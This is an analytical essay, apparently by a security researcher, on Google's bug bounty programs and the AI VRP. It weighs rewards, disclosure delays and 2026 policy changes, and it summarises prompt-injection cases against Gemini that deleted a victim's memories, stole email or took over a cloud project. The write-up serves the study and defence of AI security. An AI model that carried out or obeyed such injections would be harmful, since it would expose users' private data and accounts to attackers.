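The average at the cloud event was more than twice that in Tokyo, but six rewards at the Cloud VRP's top amount of $151,515 would account for the whole difference, so a typical cloud report may not have earned twice as much. It is also unclear whether the Tokyo count includes only valid reports. Google says researchers "filed" more than 70 there, while TechRadar and heise online call them valid. If a third of them earned nothing, the average for the rest would be about $8,600.

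Google processed 1,774 cloud reports in 2025 and paid 143 researchers about $3.5 million for cloud flaws, according to heise online. That is around $2,000 per report, a sixth of the average at the Sunnyvale cloud event. If the yearly totals include the event, it accounted for 7 percent of the reports and about 45 percent of the money.

Much of this difference would exist without the events, because Google invites people who have already done good work. Participants can also ask Google's engineers questions, as Thacker did in 2023. Someone who has never attended should therefore expect much less than $5,700 for an average AI report.

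### Whether rewards lead to full exploit chains

Google pays nothing for an injection that only makes Gemini output "I like GVRP" and up to $15,000 for one that steals a victim's email. This difference probably affects what researchers do. Behi first got Gemini to output that phrase, then went on to delete the victim's memories. Lisichkin first found a partial leak in Gemini CLI, then went on to gain control of a cloud project.

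Both cases fit the claim that rewards encourage researchers to build full chains, but researchers who succeed are more likely to publish. Nobody knows how many others found a working injection, found no harm it could cause and gave up. Some people may build full chains without being paid. Nassi and colleagues, for example, mention no reward for their calendar attacks.

The best statistical evidence is the study of Google's bounty data by Wang, Banchio and colleagues. In July 2024, Google increased some of its rewards, by up to 200 percent for the most serious flaws. It then received more high-value reports, partly because experienced participants turned to those flaws and partly because skilled newcomers joined. The study supports the idea that higher rewards attract reports of serious flaws. But it covers one change at one company, and mostly conventional bugs, so it is weaker evidence that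 refusing to pay for partial injections makes researchers complete them.

The reward structure also gives researchers a reason to keep quiet while they work. Suppose a finding is worth $1,337 now and $15,000 if the researcher can extend it. Let s be the chance of succeeding and r the chance that someone else reports the flaw first, which would reduce the reward to nothing. Waiting pays better on average if

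(1 − r) × (15,000s + 1,337(1 − s)) > 1,337

If r is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile when s is above about 2.5 percent. If r is 50 percent, s must be above about 10 percent. The formula leaves out the value of the researcher's time, but it shows that even a small chance of success can justify waiting. If the partial finding is worth nothing, the researcher loses no money by waiting.

Google will reconsider a reward when a researcher adds to a report, so someone who finds a web bug has little reason to delay reporting it. With a prompt injection, though, a fix prompted by the first report could block the attack before the researcher finishes developing it. Early reporting would be much safer for researchers if Google paid a small amount for novel partial findings and promised to judge any later attack chain against the defenses in place on the day of the first report.

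AI bug bounty programs also compete with other programs for researchers. Cubbins (2026), in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, reports that the security company XBOW used an OpenAI model to build a full Chrome exploit chain in six days. The $250,000 payment matched one that two researchers earned for a Chrome flaw in 2025, so it at most tied the record. It was more than eight times the $30,000 maximum that the AI VRP offers for a report, which gives a team that can do both kinds of work a reason to start with Chrome.

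### Whether refusals send weaker findings to the press

HiddenLayer, FireTail and Mindgard all published after Google had closed their reports, though Google had by then reopened Mindgard's. The press covered FireTail's case largely because of Google's refusal, which was the headline. But most refusals don't lead to news stories. At the rates Google gives, it receives more than 9,000 invalid reports a year across its programs, and only a handful become public disputes.

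The researchers in these disputes mostly work for companies that sell AI security, and publicity may be worth more to them than a bounty. These companies also publish findings that Google accepts, as Tenable, SafeBreach and Noma did. Rejecting a report therefore probably affects when they publish and how critical they are more than whether they publish.

The known dates are consistent with this:

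| Finding | Google's response | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, Antigravity | Closed, then reopened | 6 days |
| O'Leary, Config Connector | Accepted, then refused a reward | 102 days |
| Lisichkin, Gemini CLI workflow | Accepted and fixed | About 2 months |
| Nassi and colleagues, calendar invitations | Defenses added | More than 5 months |
| SafeBreach, phone notifications | Fixed | 290 days |

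Five cases are too few to show a trend, and O'Leary, whose report Google refused, waited longer than Lisichkin. But researchers whose reports are refused have less reason to wait before publishing, because they have no reward to protect and no fix to wait for. As a result, the public can hear about an unfixed flaw within days but not learn of a more serious one until months after Google has dealt with it. News coverage therefore overrepresents refused reports relative to fixed flaws.

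A general notice about known issues can have the same effect as refusing a report. PromptArmor published its attack without reporting it to Google because of Google's statements about known issues in Antigravity.

### Whether invitation-only events delay publication

Researchers filed more than 70 reports at the Tokyo event, yet none of the widely covered Gemini injections of 2025 appears to have come from it. Events may therefore keep strong findings out of public view for longer. Google chooses the participants, the reports go straight to its engineers, and researchers don't need press attention to get a reply.

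The 2023 leaks from Bard allow a rough comparison between ordinary reports and event reports. Rehberger reported one leak through the ordinary process and published in 2023. Carta's team found a similar one at a bugSWAT event at about the same time, and Carta published in 2024. With only one pair to compare, the difference could easily be due to how quickly each of them writes. Carta's team also published its findings from a later event, so Google evidently doesn't keep all event reports secret.

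SafeBreach's 290-day delay also weakens the claim, because its report was unrelated to any event. Google had stopped the attack by mid-November 2025, and SafeBreach waited another 201 days. Long delays seem common for accepted reports of any kind, and the effect of events is still a guess.

Google could settle the question by publishing more. Chrome reports become public automatically 14 weeks after Google closes them as fixed, whereas researchers who report bugs in other products have to request publication on Google's bug hunters' site. Under the Chrome rule, the details of SafeBreach's attack would have appeared in February 2026 instead of June. Gemini runs mostly on Google's servers, so for many of these flaws users don't need the 14 weeks to install an update. However, attackers could learn from an injection's published wording, and injections are easier to vary than most browser exploits.

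### AI-written reports and the changes of 2026

Bounty programs must now also handle AI-generated reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The curl project, which develops a data transfer tool, had already suspended its paid bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April.

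Google's open-source program had the same trouble. In March 2026, Google complained of reports with hallucinated explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and of others that described real coding mistakes in places an attacker could never reach, as Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, recounts. Over the following months, Google changed four of its programs:

| 2026 | Program | Change |
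|---|---|---|
| March | Open source | Memory corruption reports for the top two tiers of projects need a reproduction through an existing test or a patch that maintainers have merged |
| April | Open source | The lower two tiers stop paying for product vulnerabilities |
| May | Android | Kernel reports outside Google's own components need concrete proof that the flaw is exploitable on Android or Google's devices |
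| May | Chrome | The base reward for memory flaws falls to $500, and Google asks for short reports with a working reproduction |
| 1 October | Open source | Google stops accepting product vulnerability reports |
| 13 October | Chrome | The base reward rises to $2,000, with up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws |
| November | Cloud | Google offers $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control |

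The open-source details come from Rudra, and the details of the spring changes come from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the new Chrome amounts, and *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026) describes the cloud reward.

Most of these changes favor proof over explanation. Google said in the spring that AI had made long write-ups effortless to produce, and that its own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix. A file that crashes the browser is much harder to fake than a write-up. Favoring proof is a better policy than rejecting AI-assisted work, because the same kind of tool that produces worthless reports also produced XBOW's chain, which received Google's largest Chrome reward.

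Lower rewards are a cruder way to discourage bad reports, because they also discourage good ones. Researchers noted in the spring that some Chrome rewards were a tenth of their former size. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google reversed part of the cut about five months later. Google may have found that it was losing reports it wanted, although its growing ability to filter reports could equally explain the change.

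The pause in the open-source program is more drastic. According to heise online, that program received 192 reports in 2025, fewer than four a week, and rewarded 62 of them, a respectable success rate. Even a tenfold increase would bring fewer than 40 reports a week, but each one can take time from a volunteer maintainer as well as a Google engineer. Until the update Google has promised for early 2027, researchers can still earn between $100 and $15,000 for a security patch if it stays in the project for a month.

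Google's own use of AI also reduces what outsiders can earn. Keverenge reports that one of Google's agents, PageBreak, found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's web applications. An outsider who reports one of these flaws earns nothing, and usually can't tell in advance that Google has already found it.

### The AI VRP's position

Google does not appear to have announced a comparable change to the AI VRP in 2026. If the program's launch terms still apply, Google may pay a quality bonus for the kind of explanation its Chrome team now considers easy to generate.

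The pause could also send more reports to the AI VRP. In its October notice, Google encouraged open-source researchers to "find impact across our other VRP programs" (quoted by Poireault). Most will have nothing to report about Gemini, but people who submit AI-written reports in bulk may send them to the AI VRP anyway.

Invalid prompt injection reports take a lot of work to disprove. For a Chrome bug, an engineer can run the reproduction automatically and see whether the browser crashes. To check an injection, the engineer may need two accounts, the right settings and a dozen attempts, and even if they all fail, the attack may still work sometimes. Google could automate some of this work by setting up test accounts that contain random secrets and having Gemini regularly summarize their email. A researcher who sent an injection to one of these accounts and obtained its secret would have proved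 the leak, regardless of how the report was written.
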